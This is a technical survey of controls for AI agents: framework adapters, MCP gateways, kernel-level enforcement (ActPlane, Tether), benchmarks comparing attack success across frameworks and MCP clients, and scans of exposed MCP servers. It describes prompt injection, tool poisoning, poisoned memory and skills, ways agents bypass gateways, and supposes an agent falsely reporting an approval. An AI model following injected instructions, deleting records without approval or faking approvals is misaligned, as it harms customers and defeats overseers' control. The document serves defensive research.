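| Framework | Where the recommended adapter attaches | What it can do about a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Middleware around each tool call | Check the tool's name and arguments, then refuse the call |
| Google ADK | Plugin callback before each tool | Check the name and content, and require approval for listed tools |
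| OpenAI Agents SDK | Run hook at the start of a tool call | Check the tool's name, but not which records a database query would delete |
| AutoGen | Handler for messages between agents | Check the call if the installed software identifies it as a tool call, otherwise only scan its text |
| smolagents | Callback after each step | Report a deletion that has already happened |

An older method in the smolagents adapter wrapped each tool and could check a call before it ran, but Microsoft deprecated it in favour of the framework's own callback. Developers who switch to the callback can report calls but no longer block them, even though the toolkit's conformance rules require a check before every tool call. For the OpenAI SDK, the toolkit offers a separate wrapper that also looks for forbidden patterns, but developers have to add it to each tool.

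The contract handles approval crudely. Its common policy has one switch for human approval, and when the switch is on, the standard check blocks every call, including harmless lookups. Some adapters add a list of sensitive tools, which suits the deletion rule better. The adapter for PydanticAI, another agent framework, gets a yes or no from a function supplied by the developer, so the approver's name must come from elsewhere.

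The required audit record is also limited to the time, the type of event, the tool's name, whether the adapter allowed the call and the reason for any refusal. It doesn't include the customer's number or the approver. Adapters must leave out the raw arguments if they contain personal data such as an email address. That is sensible for privacy, but a company that identifies customers by email would need another way to record whose account the agent tried to delete.

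### The cost of keeping adapters working

Adapters still save a lot of work. With five frameworks and ten rules, a company needs five adapters and ten rules instead of fifty framework-specific rules. Adapters save the most work when the rules change more often than the frameworks do.

Each adapter depends on two products that keep changing. Bernstein's *Adapter contracts* describes this problem for a project that connects to command-line coding agents. When a new release of an agent drops or renames an option, the adapter can break silently, because the agent still starts but its output has the wrong form. Bernstein checks for such changes three times a day and stops its build when it finds one. Few companies would watch their safety controls this closely, although a silent failure matters more in a safety control than in a connection to a coding agent.

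The toolkit has changed quickly. Version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five, according to *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake. PyPI's *Framework adapters for the Agent Governance Toolkit* directs users of the old framework-specific packages to a migration guide. Microsoft's *Agent Governance* describes the software as a public preview whose interfaces may change before general release. The policy engine has 15 adapters, according to a Microsoft tutorial that also explains how developers can write their own for any framework without one.

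A single policy can also miss some agents within the toolkit. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the Python and .NET versions write agents' identities in one format and the TypeScript, Rust and Go versions in another. A rule that permits or forbids agents by the first part of their identity therefore matches only one group. Microsoft planned to unify the formats in version 4.0 and advised developers to write rules that match both until then.

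### What Microsoft tested

Microsoft reports that the policy engine decides in under 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. The toolkit adds no other delay for one agent in one process. When agents exchange messages across a network, identity checks and network delays raise the total to 5 to 50 milliseconds per exchange. Both delays are small compared with a model's response time.

The launch announcement also lists more than 9,500 tests. These show that the code does what its developers intended, but they don't measure how often the toolkit prevents harm in a working agent. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* describes nine sets of tests, one for each of the toolkit's specifications. The Python version passes all nine. Microsoft rates the TypeScript and .NET versions "Standard", a level that includes audit records and the adapter contract, but the tests it lists for those versions cover neither.

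Microsoft acknowledges that if a developer installs the toolkit without loading a policy, it allows every action while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". This contradicts the launch announcement, which promised security by default. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that refuses any action without explicit permission. Microsoft also acknowledges that the audit log records attempts and decisions without verifying outcomes, so an auditor would need the database's own log to confirm that customer 4471's record was deleted.

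Independent evidence is sparse. Rubinlake recommends a limited trial and found no production deployments, though Microsoft's conformance page lists one at Dayos, a company that uses the toolkit's rules with Google's ADK. Rubinlake reports that outside testers judged the architecture sound in theory but found ways to bypass the enforcement. It also expects most teams to have difficulty deciding who owns the policy files, because every rule change means editing, testing and deploying software, so a compliance officer who wants a new approval rule would have to wait for an engineer.

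In June 2026 Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification, which the toolkit's next version will use for its policies. A company writes one file that sets which policy runs at up to eight points in the agent's loop, including before and after each tool call. The policy can allow an action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it to someone else. In Microsoft's example, a rule against sending email outside the company gives the same result in Python and JavaScript when both supply the same information.

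That test starts after the application running the agent has done the hardest part, which is supplying everything the policy needs to know about the session, including earlier tool calls and approvals. If one framework's application passes on Ana Costa's approval and another's leaves it out, the same policy will allow a deletion in the first and refuse it in the second, even though the policy engine worked correctly both times. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft ACS Adds Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that adoption depends on the adapters as much as on the specification.

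### Gateways and the case for a fixed boundary

A gateway avoids most adapter work because it checks each tool call after the call has left the framework. Microsoft's toolkit includes a gateway for MCP, and the toolkit's conformance rules require a policy check on every MCP tool call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells another as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, explained the reasoning behind such designs in January 2026.

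In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker says people use agents because they find their own way around unexpected problems. Controls inside the agent have to restrict that flexibility, and it is hard to prove that they always hold. Brooker therefore wants a fixed, deterministic layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. In AgentCore, the environment that runs the agent blocks all network traffic except to the gateway. The limits then hold regardless of what text reaches the model, so a company can work out the worst case without predicting every prompt injection.

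Brooker's own example also shows the main difficulty, which is that a rule can depend on information that isn't in the tool call. The post describes a hypothetical rule that no refund may exceed the purchase price and that each order gets only one refund. The policy it prints requires only that the caller be the refund agent and the amount be below 500, so it would allow a refund of 450 on a purchase of 40. To enforce the hypothetical rule, the gateway would also need the price of the order and a record of earlier refunds.

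*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this problem is common. The study found 1,361 policies in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. Of the 1,127 policies that software could in principle check from actions or file contents, only 26.4% contained all the necessary details. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs its tests, and 9.4% depended on the task. Business rules may be more self-contained than coding instructions. But the deletion rule belongs in the task-dependent group, since Zheng and colleagues put an instruction not to update software "without approval" there.

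The objection to Brooker is that a fixed boundary knows little about the task. That justifies giving the boundary more information, but it is a poor reason to move it inside the agent. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction could also report an approval that nobody gave, so a gateway should get approvals from a system the agent cannot change. Some rules, such as a limit of one refund per order, depend on earlier events. For these, AWS released Dogwood in August, which extends Cedar to the history of an agent's tool calls.

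Brooker's post uses a product to illustrate an argument and reports no tests against attacks. The guarantee also depends on the network restriction, because without it an agent with a local MCP server or a command line could bypass the gateway.

### ActPlane

Checks on tool calls miss some effects of the programs an agent runs. ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2026, therefore enforces rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It checks events such as a program starting, a file changing or a network connection opening. Depending on the rule, it blocks the operation, ends the program or sends the agent a reminder.

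The kernel applies these checks whichever framework started the program, so ActPlane needs no adapter to enforce them. One of its example rules, taken from a real project, forbids an agent from deleting files in a data folder. The policy identifies the agent by its program name, in this case Anthropic's Claude Code, so a company would have to add its other agents to the policy, though this is far less work than writing an adapter.

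ActPlane deals with missing context by having an agent write the detailed rules, because the agent has already read the project and the task. A model wrote working rules for all 607 policies that ActPlane could enforce, at about three cents per policy. Rules loaded before the agent starts take priority, and the agent can add restrictions but cannot weaken those it inherits. A compromised agent could therefore fail to add restrictions, but it couldn't remove the company's ban on deleting data.

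The evaluation tested 38 rules on 190 recordings of coding work, 76 that complied with a rule and 114 that broke one. The agent could continue for up to five steps from the end of each recording. A violation counted as correctly handled only if the agent then returned to compliance, so blocking the violation was not enough.

| System | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs wrongly disturbed (of 76) | Overall score |
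|---|---|---|---|
| Model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Fixed patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| Data-flow tracking on tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

ActPlane did about as well as the others on direct violations and much better on indirect ones. Explaining violations to the agent mattered as much as running in the kernel. When ActPlane explained which rule the agent had broken, the agent then complied in 97.7% of the detected cases. Without explanations, ActPlane detected almost as many violations, but the agent complied afterwards in only 31.4% of those cases. The full version also interfered with almost a quarter of the compliant runs, mostly because the model had written rules that were too broad.

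A second test used 361 workplace tasks that ask an agent to do something unsafe, such as stealing passwords or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended in harm, and 28 of those still did with it, a 74% reduction. But the model that wrote the rules had read the task descriptions, which in this benchmark contain the harmful request. An instruction hidden in an email would not be in the description, so ActPlane might do worse against prompt injection. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it.

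The most important failures for the deletion rule are those where the agent changed a database inside a separate service. ActPlane can block the deletion of a file, but it doesn't detect a deleted row in a database that another program manages. The slowdown from ActPlane was modest, at 1.9% on a replay of agent work with 32 rules and at most 8.4% on a demanding software build with 100 rules.

The workplace tasks ran in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, and the 190 recordings ran in OpenAI's Codex. This shows that ActPlane works under more than one framework, but because the tasks and rules differed, it doesn't show whether one rule works equally well in both.

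### Tether

To deal with commands whose effects are hard to predict, *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer over the computer's files and holds its outgoing network requests. It records what the command does and compares this with the policy. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

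Tether also keeps track of where sensitive data goes. Each file has a label, such as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and so does the agent's working memory. If the agent's label is T and it reads a file r with the label σ(r), its new label is

T ⊔ σ(r)

For these four labels, ⊔ means the more restrictive of the two labels being combined. Copying a file copies its label. A rule can then allow an agent to upload a report while the report contains only public data, and refuse the same upload once someone has added sensitive data. A check on a single command can't distinguish these cases, because the command is identical both times.

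The researchers wrote the policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved seven properties of it, including that Secret data never leaves the local machine. The proofs assume that Tether correctly determines what each command did. To test that assumption, the researchers had an agent attack an early version, and 40% of its attempts succeeded because of gaps in the tracing. After they fixed the gaps, no attempts succeeded against the third version in a small test with ten tasks.

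The main evaluation replayed recorded work by coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews proposed actions, caught 91.6% of the same attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. When the researchers gave Auto Mode their policy as well, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and its false-alarm rate fell to 3.5%, lower than Tether's.

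Several conditions favoured Tether. The researchers refined its policy by checking earlier drafts against the benchmark's recordings, so a new set of tasks would probably produce more errors. They also set labels and permitted websites for each task, as a company would have to. An agent in a recording also cannot respond to a refusal by trying something else.

The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could model every action. Among the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted change to a program was malicious. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background programs or databases. Tether can detect these and block them or ask the user, but it can't yet work out what they do. For example, it could stop an agent from connecting to the customer database,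 but it couldn't let the agent delete customer 4471 while preventing it from deleting customer 4472.

### The deletion rule in three places

Suppose the support agent tries to delete customer 4471, and Ana Costa is the manager who has to approve it. Each place of control has different information about the request:

| Place | Information it has | What it can decide | What it can record |
|---|---|---|---|
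| Framework hook | The tool and its arguments, plus whatever the application supplies about the user and the conversation | Hold this deletion until Costa approves, if the hook runs before the tool | The request, its context and Costa's answer, if the adapter keeps them |
| Gateway | The tool, its arguments and the identity in the access token | Refuse the deletion unless the company's approval system has a matching entry | Every attempt that reaches it, in one format for all frameworks |
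| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections | Block the agent's direct route to the database | Which program tried to connect, where and when |

The framework is the best place to ask Costa because it can show her the conversation, where she might notice that the customer never requested the deletion and that the idea came from an email. Enforcing her answer there is less reliable, since coverage differs between frameworks and one faulty adapter can let the call through.

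The gateway can enforce Costa's decision more consistently across frameworks. After she approves, the approval system stores her name, the customer's number and the time, and the gateway checks for that entry before it forwards the call. It would apply the same check to a smolagents agent whose hook runs too late and a LangChain agent whose hook works properly. MCP clients sometimes have to resend a call, so the approval should remain valid for a repeat of the same deletion, but not for any other customer. The gateway has no information about why the agent requested the deletion, so the auditor still needs the framework's record of the conversation, with a shared identifier linking it to the gateway's records.

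The operating system cannot apply the rule itself, but it can make the gateway's check hard to avoid by blocking every other connection from the agent's machine to the database. The security team could see from the record of a blocked connection that an agent had tried to reach the database another way, which the gateway's log would not show. The record would not identify a customer.

This arrangement needs adapters only for the request to Costa and the record of the conversation. A broken adapter will probably just block a deletion and inconvenience an employee, whereas the same fault could wrongly delete a customer's record if the company relied on the adapter for enforcement.

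### Blocking a deletion or making it costly

A company can reasonably say that it blocks unapproved deletions by agents if the database accepts deletions only through the gateway and the gateway refuses any without a matching approval. The company can test this claim, which covers one effect and every route an agent could take to it. If the control is an adapter in a framework where agents can also use a command line, the company can claim only that it stops ordinary mistakes and makes a deliberate attack harder.

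ActPlane, at 74%, also reduces harm without fully preventing it. The remaining failures were of particular kinds, including changes inside database services, so an attacker who knew this would choose those kinds and succeed more often than the average suggests. Tether comes closer to fully blocking the actions it models. For other actions, a company has to forbid whole categories, such as all direct database use, or accept that some attacks will succeed.

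Forbidding more also causes more false alarms. Sistla and colleagues point out that attacks are rare in normal use, so most of what a monitor blocks will be harmless. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether's false-alarm rate of 4.7% would give a company about 47 false alarms for each attack. Sending each one to Ana Costa would cause the prompt fatigue that NIST warns about, and the gateway cannot check how carefully she reads a request.

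## Experiments that change the framework and hold the model fixed

Researchers measure how much a framework matters by running the same model on the same tasks in several frameworks and comparing how well the agents resist attacks. For a single model, the published gaps between frameworks range from under two points out of 100 to more than 40. Researchers did not install the same control in each framework in any of these experiments, so the results are much better evidence about how agents behave than about whether a portable control would work.

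### Isolating the framework

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, treats an agent as a combination of a model M, a framework H and an environment E. To isolate the framework's effect, a researcher changes H and keeps M and E the same. If the support agent repeatedly deletes the wrong customer in one framework but not in another, the framework is the likely cause.

The main comparison in *HarnessSafe* (2026) covers seven pairings of a framework with a model and does not hold the model fixed across them. The pairings include OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Codex scored higher than Claude Code for stopping attacks early (62.3 against 58.7), but a larger share of attacks succeeded against it (3.96% against 1.27%). Either difference could come from the model. The results are still useful to a company choosing between those two pairings.

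Testing a single model isn't enough either, because a framework may suit one model and not another. Statisticians call this an interaction. *Harness Matters* (2026), a November study of web agents, looked for one across six frameworks and seven models, using a regression of this form:

log(P / (1 − P)) = framework + model + (framework × model) + attack type + task

P is the probability that an attack succeeds. The framework × model term captures how a framework's effect varies between models, and the task term accounts for differences in task difficulty. The framework, the model and their interaction all affected security. For each of them, the chance of a result at least this strong would be below 10⁻⁴⁵ if it had no effect. These probabilities don't measure how large the effects are.

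### Eight models in three frameworks

In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight open-weight models in the open-source frameworks OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw. The agents used working tools on invented inboxes, files and bank accounts. They faced malicious requests from users, prompt injection in outside content, false entries in memory, and poisoned skills (skills are add-on packages of instructions and code).

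Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored every run out of 100. For most tasks, preventing harm counted for 60% of the score, recognising the attack for 20% and finishing the legitimate work for 20%.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | NanoClaw | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0 | 43.8 | 55.4 | 15.2 |
| GLM-5 | 62.3 | 71.7 | 67.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.2 | 51.6 | 58.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 51.4 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 4.1 |
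| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4 | 41.7 | 38.0 | 3.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.5 | 45.2 | 47.5 | 2.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 1.5 |
| Average | 51.8 | 50.4 | 52.3 | 1.9 |

The averages are almost equal because the models moved in opposite directions. Hermes was the worst framework for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the best for GLM-5.

Some of the smaller shifts are probably noise. Li and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark four times with GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5, and the standard deviation of the score was between 2.2 and 7.9 points, depending on the model and the class of attack. The average over four classes varies less, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points for GLM-5 and 2.5 for MiniMax-M2.5 if the errors in each class are independent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain GLM-5's range of 9.4 points, but it could fully explain MiniMax-M2.5's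 range of 1.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no repeat runs, but its scores would have to vary much more than those of the other two models for chance to explain its gap of 15.2 points.

Li and colleagues read the Hermes transcripts and found a partial explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low score. Hermes has a stricter interface for tool permissions, so the model's exploratory tool calls failed earlier and more runs ended unfinished. A stricter permission system may therefore have lowered a security score, which is a problem for anyone using such scores to choose a framework. But unfinished work can't explain the whole gap, because judging by its results in OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have lost only about ten points if it had finished no legitimate work.

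In two other benchmarks, the framework's effect on safety also depended on the model. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 pairings of model and framework and found that the safety ranking of models can change substantially between frameworks. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the framework affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. The AgentCanary scores loosely fit this pattern, since the three models with the widest ranges also have the three highest averages.

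The model can matter more than the framework. In *V³AST-Bench*, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol each passed 97.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks when run in Codex, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points.

### AutoGen and CrewAI

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) found a much larger average difference between two frameworks. They built the same university information system in AutoGen and in CrewAI, then tried 13 attacks on each with five models. The attacks were attempts to extract confidential details of the system, reach internal network addresses, misuse tools and run improper database queries. Agents refused 34 of 65 attacks in AutoGen (52.3%) and 20 of 65 in CrewAI (30.8%).

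All five models refused more attacks in AutoGen than in CrewAI, but Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for ten of the 14 extra refusals. Grok 2 refused eight attacks in AutoGen and two in CrewAI, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each refused one more in AutoGen. With 65 tests per framework, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in refusal rates runs from about 5 to 38 percentage points. This interval is too narrow because its calculation assumes independent tests, and these tests reuse the same 13 attacks.

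Eleven of the 13 attacks were also worded differently in the two systems, so the framework was not the only thing that changed. On the two attacks with identical wording, agents refused 5 of 10 attempts in AutoGen and 3 of 10 in CrewAI. AutoGen agents again refused more often, but by only two attempts. One of the identically worded attacks was a request for a student's details. Nguyen and Husain describe it as a baseline test using legitimate data, yet they counted an answer to it as a successful attack.

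The two systems also coordinated their agents differently. In AutoGen, one agent handed the whole conversation to another, while in CrewAI a central agent assigned subtasks and collected the results. Nguyen and Husain suggest that handoffs give a model more opportunities to refuse, and that the full conversation makes an attack easier to recognise. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects from the effect of the different wording.

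Nguyen and Husain also recount an earlier test of the same two frameworks by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 used the same instructions, model and tools in both, and concluded that most of the risks did not depend on the framework. This comparison was better controlled, but it covered only one model.

The scoring rule limits what the experiment can show about controls, because it counted an attack as successful if the agent attempted a forbidden action, even if an outside safeguard blocked it. A gateway that stopped every unapproved deletion would therefore not have improved either framework's score.

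### Four frameworks for web agents

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WebTrap Park*, tested agents that operate a web browser, using 1,226 tasks. They recorded the agents' clicks and typing in the web pages themselves, which avoids the problem of converting each framework's logs. The score is the percentage of attacks that fail. With GPT-4o as the model, the four frameworks scored as follows:

| Framework | Malicious user requests | Prompt injection | Deceptive websites | Average |
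|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 91.80% | 79.17% | 61.25% | 77.41% |
| SeeAct | 93.82% | 73.25% | 61.00% | 76.02% |
| Browser Use (text) | 92.02% | 71.27% | 53.50% | 72.26% |
| Skyvern-AI | 78.60% | 71.16% | 35.25% | 61.67% |

Deceptive websites account for more than half of the gap between Agent-E and Skyvern-AI. On prompt injection alone, all four frameworks were within about eight points of each other, so a benchmark with a different mix of attacks would have produced a different gap.

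The ranking also changes with the model. With Claude 4 Sonnet, Skyvern-AI scored 72.29% and Agent-E 70.09%. A single setting can matter as much as the choice of framework. With the same model, Browser Use scored 80.08% with vision on and 65.01% with it off. A company that standardises on one framework could still get very different agents if each team chooses its own settings.

An agent that gets lost before it reaches the trap scores as well as one that recognises the trap, so a high score isn't always a sign of good judgement. *Harness Matters* adjusts its attack results for capability, but WebTrap Park doesn't adjust its score.

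### Seven applications that share MCP

Host applications can respond very differently to the same attack even when they all use MCP. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven hosts, which they call clients, in November 2025. They tried four kinds of tool poisoning on each, aimed at reading sensitive files, logging the user's activity, creating phishing links and running remote scripts.

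The applications prevented the attack in 16 of the 28 tests and partly limited it in seven. In the other five, the attack succeeded.

| Application | Model | Prevented | Partly limited | Succeeded | Warns users | Keeps an audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Partly |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partly | Unknown |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partly | Partly |
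| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partly | Unknown |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Partly | No |
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 | No | No |

The applications' safeguards also differed. Five applications passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them for malicious instructions, and the other two checked them only partly. Only Cline kept a complete log that users could read. Huang and colleagues recommend that applications check descriptions when a tool is registered, show users every tool argument and run tools in a sandbox. They judged existing sandboxes from documentation, without testing them.

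Huang and colleagues' list of models doesn't support their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They base it on the same model giving different results in different clients, but only Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue used Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. Each of those prevented three of the four attacks and partly limited the other. The partly limited attack was different in each, so the client still made some difference, but much less than the full table suggests. Cursor, which did worst, ran an unspecified mix of models.

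Much of the protection also came from the model. Huang and colleagues attribute several of the safe results to the model's refusals rather than to a check in the application. A company that switched to a model that refuses less often could lose that protection, even if it changed nothing else.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, report the same experiment. The applications, software versions, month, four tests and public repository all match, as do three of the four researchers, so the agreement between the two papers is not a replication. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard mainly add a set of risk ratings based on published vulnerability reports. They rate Cline as high risk, although the tests led the researchers to name it as one of the two most secure applications.

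### Why the gaps differ

| Study | Models | Frameworks | What the score measures | Gap between average scores | Largest gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8 | 3 | Harm, recognition and finished work | 1.9 | 15.2 |
| Nguyen and Husain | 5 | 2 | Refusals, with blocked attempts counted as failures | 21.5 | 46.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4 | Attacks that fail | Not applicable | 15.7 |

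The seven MCP applications don't belong in this table, because the models varied with the applications.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from averaging across models. Li and colleagues' largest gap for any single model is close to the gap Wu and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues would have reported a large framework effect if they had tested only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and almost none if they had tested only MiniMax-M2.5.

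In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, all five models moved in the same direction, so averaging did not hide the gap. The models may have moved the same way because they all faced the same differences in wording and in how the agents worked together. The figures for single models are noisy because each model faced only 13 attacks per framework. One changed answer moves a model's refusal rate by 7.7 percentage points, which is more than the entire range for six of the eight models in AgentCanary.

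The tasks and frameworks differ too. A browser agent that clicks a deceptive button and a personal assistant that trusts a false memory fail in different ways, and there is no reason to expect the choice of framework to affect both in the same way. GPT-4o and the other models in Nguyen and Husain's experiment are also old. Newer models may resist more attacks overall, but if *V³AST-Bench*'s finding about stronger models holds, the choice of framework could matter more for them.

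### Testing the same control in each framework

A control can work better in a framework with a lower security score. Suppose the support agent is run 1,000 times in each framework and attempts 40 unapproved deletions in framework A and 10 in framework B, which gives A the lower score. If the company then adds the deletion rule to both, the rule might stop all 40 attempts in A but only five of the 10 in B.

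Several studies have run part of the experiment that would detect this. Li and colleagues tested three add-on defences with five models, but only in OpenClaw. One defence, Shield, raised Qwen3.5-35B's overall score from 41.5 to 49.5 but slightly lowered GLM-5's, from 61.6 to 60.8. A defence's effect therefore depends on the model, and it may well depend on the framework too. Hossain and colleagues also changed the model behind their policy gate, but used only LangChain.

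In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu and colleagues came closest to a common layer by giving three multi-agent frameworks the same task interface, tool wrapper and log format. They used it to run the tasks and record the agents' behaviour, but did not compare results with and without a common rule that blocks calls.

An experiment on portability would run each model in each framework with and without the same control. For a framework f, let n be the number of unapproved deletions the agent attempts while the control is on, and b the number that reach the database. The leak rate is then

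L(f) = b / n

Researchers would compare this rate across frameworks, along with the number of approved deletions that the control wrongly stops. They would have to count attempts from outside the framework, for instance from the database and operating system, because a hook that misses a call also fails to log it. Testing the rule at a gateway as well as in each framework's hooks would show how many leaks come from the adapters.

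The experiment would need many attempts. If no unapproved deletion gets through in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A cautious model might rarely attempt an unapproved deletion, so researchers could also feed the same recorded tool calls into every framework. They would still need live runs to see how agents respond to a refusal.

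Some runs should include approved deletions, so an auditor can check whether each framework's record names the manager. Others should have the approvals service switched off, to find controls that fail open, as CrewAI's hooks do by default. A test in which everything works would not reveal this.

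## What scans and vulnerability reports show about MCP in use

Internet scans show that many public MCP servers let anyone use their tools without logging in. These scans cover servers that other people run, whereas controlled experiments use servers that researchers set up themselves. Most flaws in published vulnerability reports are specific to one product or one operator's settings, and few come from something that all MCP software shares.

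### Two scans of public servers

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, for text typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were MCP servers.

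| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Many of the open servers are probably harmless. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection and found mostly tests and demonstrations, with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer-record system, intended for internal use and mistakenly left without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. An approval rule in the company's agent frameworks would not have protected these records, because a stranger could send requests straight to the server. Zhou and colleagues don't give the size of their selection, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 3,233 open servers are like this one.

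The total also includes duplicates, because the researchers counted each combination of internet address and port as a separate server. When they examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they removed 387 as redundant, for instance because one service ran at several addresses.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, collected candidate MCP servers from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and public records of website certificates. On four days between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla tried to connect to up to 4,110 candidates per run. The four runs confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla audited 414 of them with automated tests and found deficient authentication in 380 (91.8%).

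This looks much worse than Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%, but "deficient" here means that a server doesn't use OAuth. The 380 therefore include servers that require a fixed token or an API key. The two studies are easier to compare when both use the same definition:

| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.5% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No credential of any kind | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

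Padilla's servers do worse on OAuth than those Zhou and colleagues studied, but a larger share require some kind of credential. The 464 servers are those confirmed in the third run, the only run for which Padilla reports how many required no credential. Padilla counted servers that accepted a tool call without a credential, while Zhou and colleagues counted servers that exposed their tools without one, which may be a slightly broader group.

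The 91.8% is also probably too high for public MCP servers as a whole, because Padilla's audit left out servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error. A well-protected server therefore had little chance of being among the 414.

In the three days between Padilla's third and fourth runs, 193 of the 464 confirmed servers disappeared. Padilla attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as previews and experiments, which is plausible for many of them. But in the three days before the third run, the number of confirmed servers had risen from 140 to 464 while the list of candidates grew by only 13%, so some of the rise and fall may come from the scanning method.

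Padilla also found 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands without a credential. An outsider doesn't need to manipulate an agent to do damage on a server with such a tool.

### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well servers had implemented OAuth. All 119 servers they could fully test had at least one flaw, and they found 325 flaws in total. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's connection to the server.

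The most common flaw concerned dynamic client registration, which lets a new application register with an authorization server automatically. On 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register an application and choose any address to receive users' login codes. An impostor could then obtain a user's code if the user approved the request. On 72 of the 119 servers, the approval page did not show users that address, which makes an impostor harder to notice.

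The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the scan, and they are not a random sample. Zhou and colleagues excluded 316 servers because strict company access controls kept the researchers out. Those servers are the most likely to have good security, so the finding that every server had a flaw applies only to servers that let outsiders register and log in.

### Servers the scans cannot reach

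Neither scan covers servers that run on a user's own machine or inside a company's private network. A company would normally keep its customer database on its private network, so the scans provide little evidence of whether agents can delete records without permission. Both scans ended before the protocol was revised on 28 July 2026, so they can't show whether the revision helped.

The official MCP registry gives some idea of how many servers run locally. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers there on 22 August 2026. Almost half could be installed locally as packages, including 5% of the total that also had a hosted version.

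A registry entry doesn't mean that a server works. Afsar took a random sample of 400 local packages distributed through the JavaScript registry npm and tried to start each one once. Of these, 195 completed the opening exchange, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials and two were unavailable. A company that used the registry as an inventory of MCP in use would count many servers that don't work and miss its own private ones.

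### How many tool labels are accurate

MCP's risk labels help only if developers fill them in correctly. Researchers can read the labels by connecting to a server, but to check them they have to find out what each tool does.

Among Afsar's working servers, 194 offered at least one tool. Of these, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. Overall, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had no labels, compared with 41.5% in an earlier hand-picked set that included well-known servers. Studies of popular servers are therefore likely to overstate how common labelling is.

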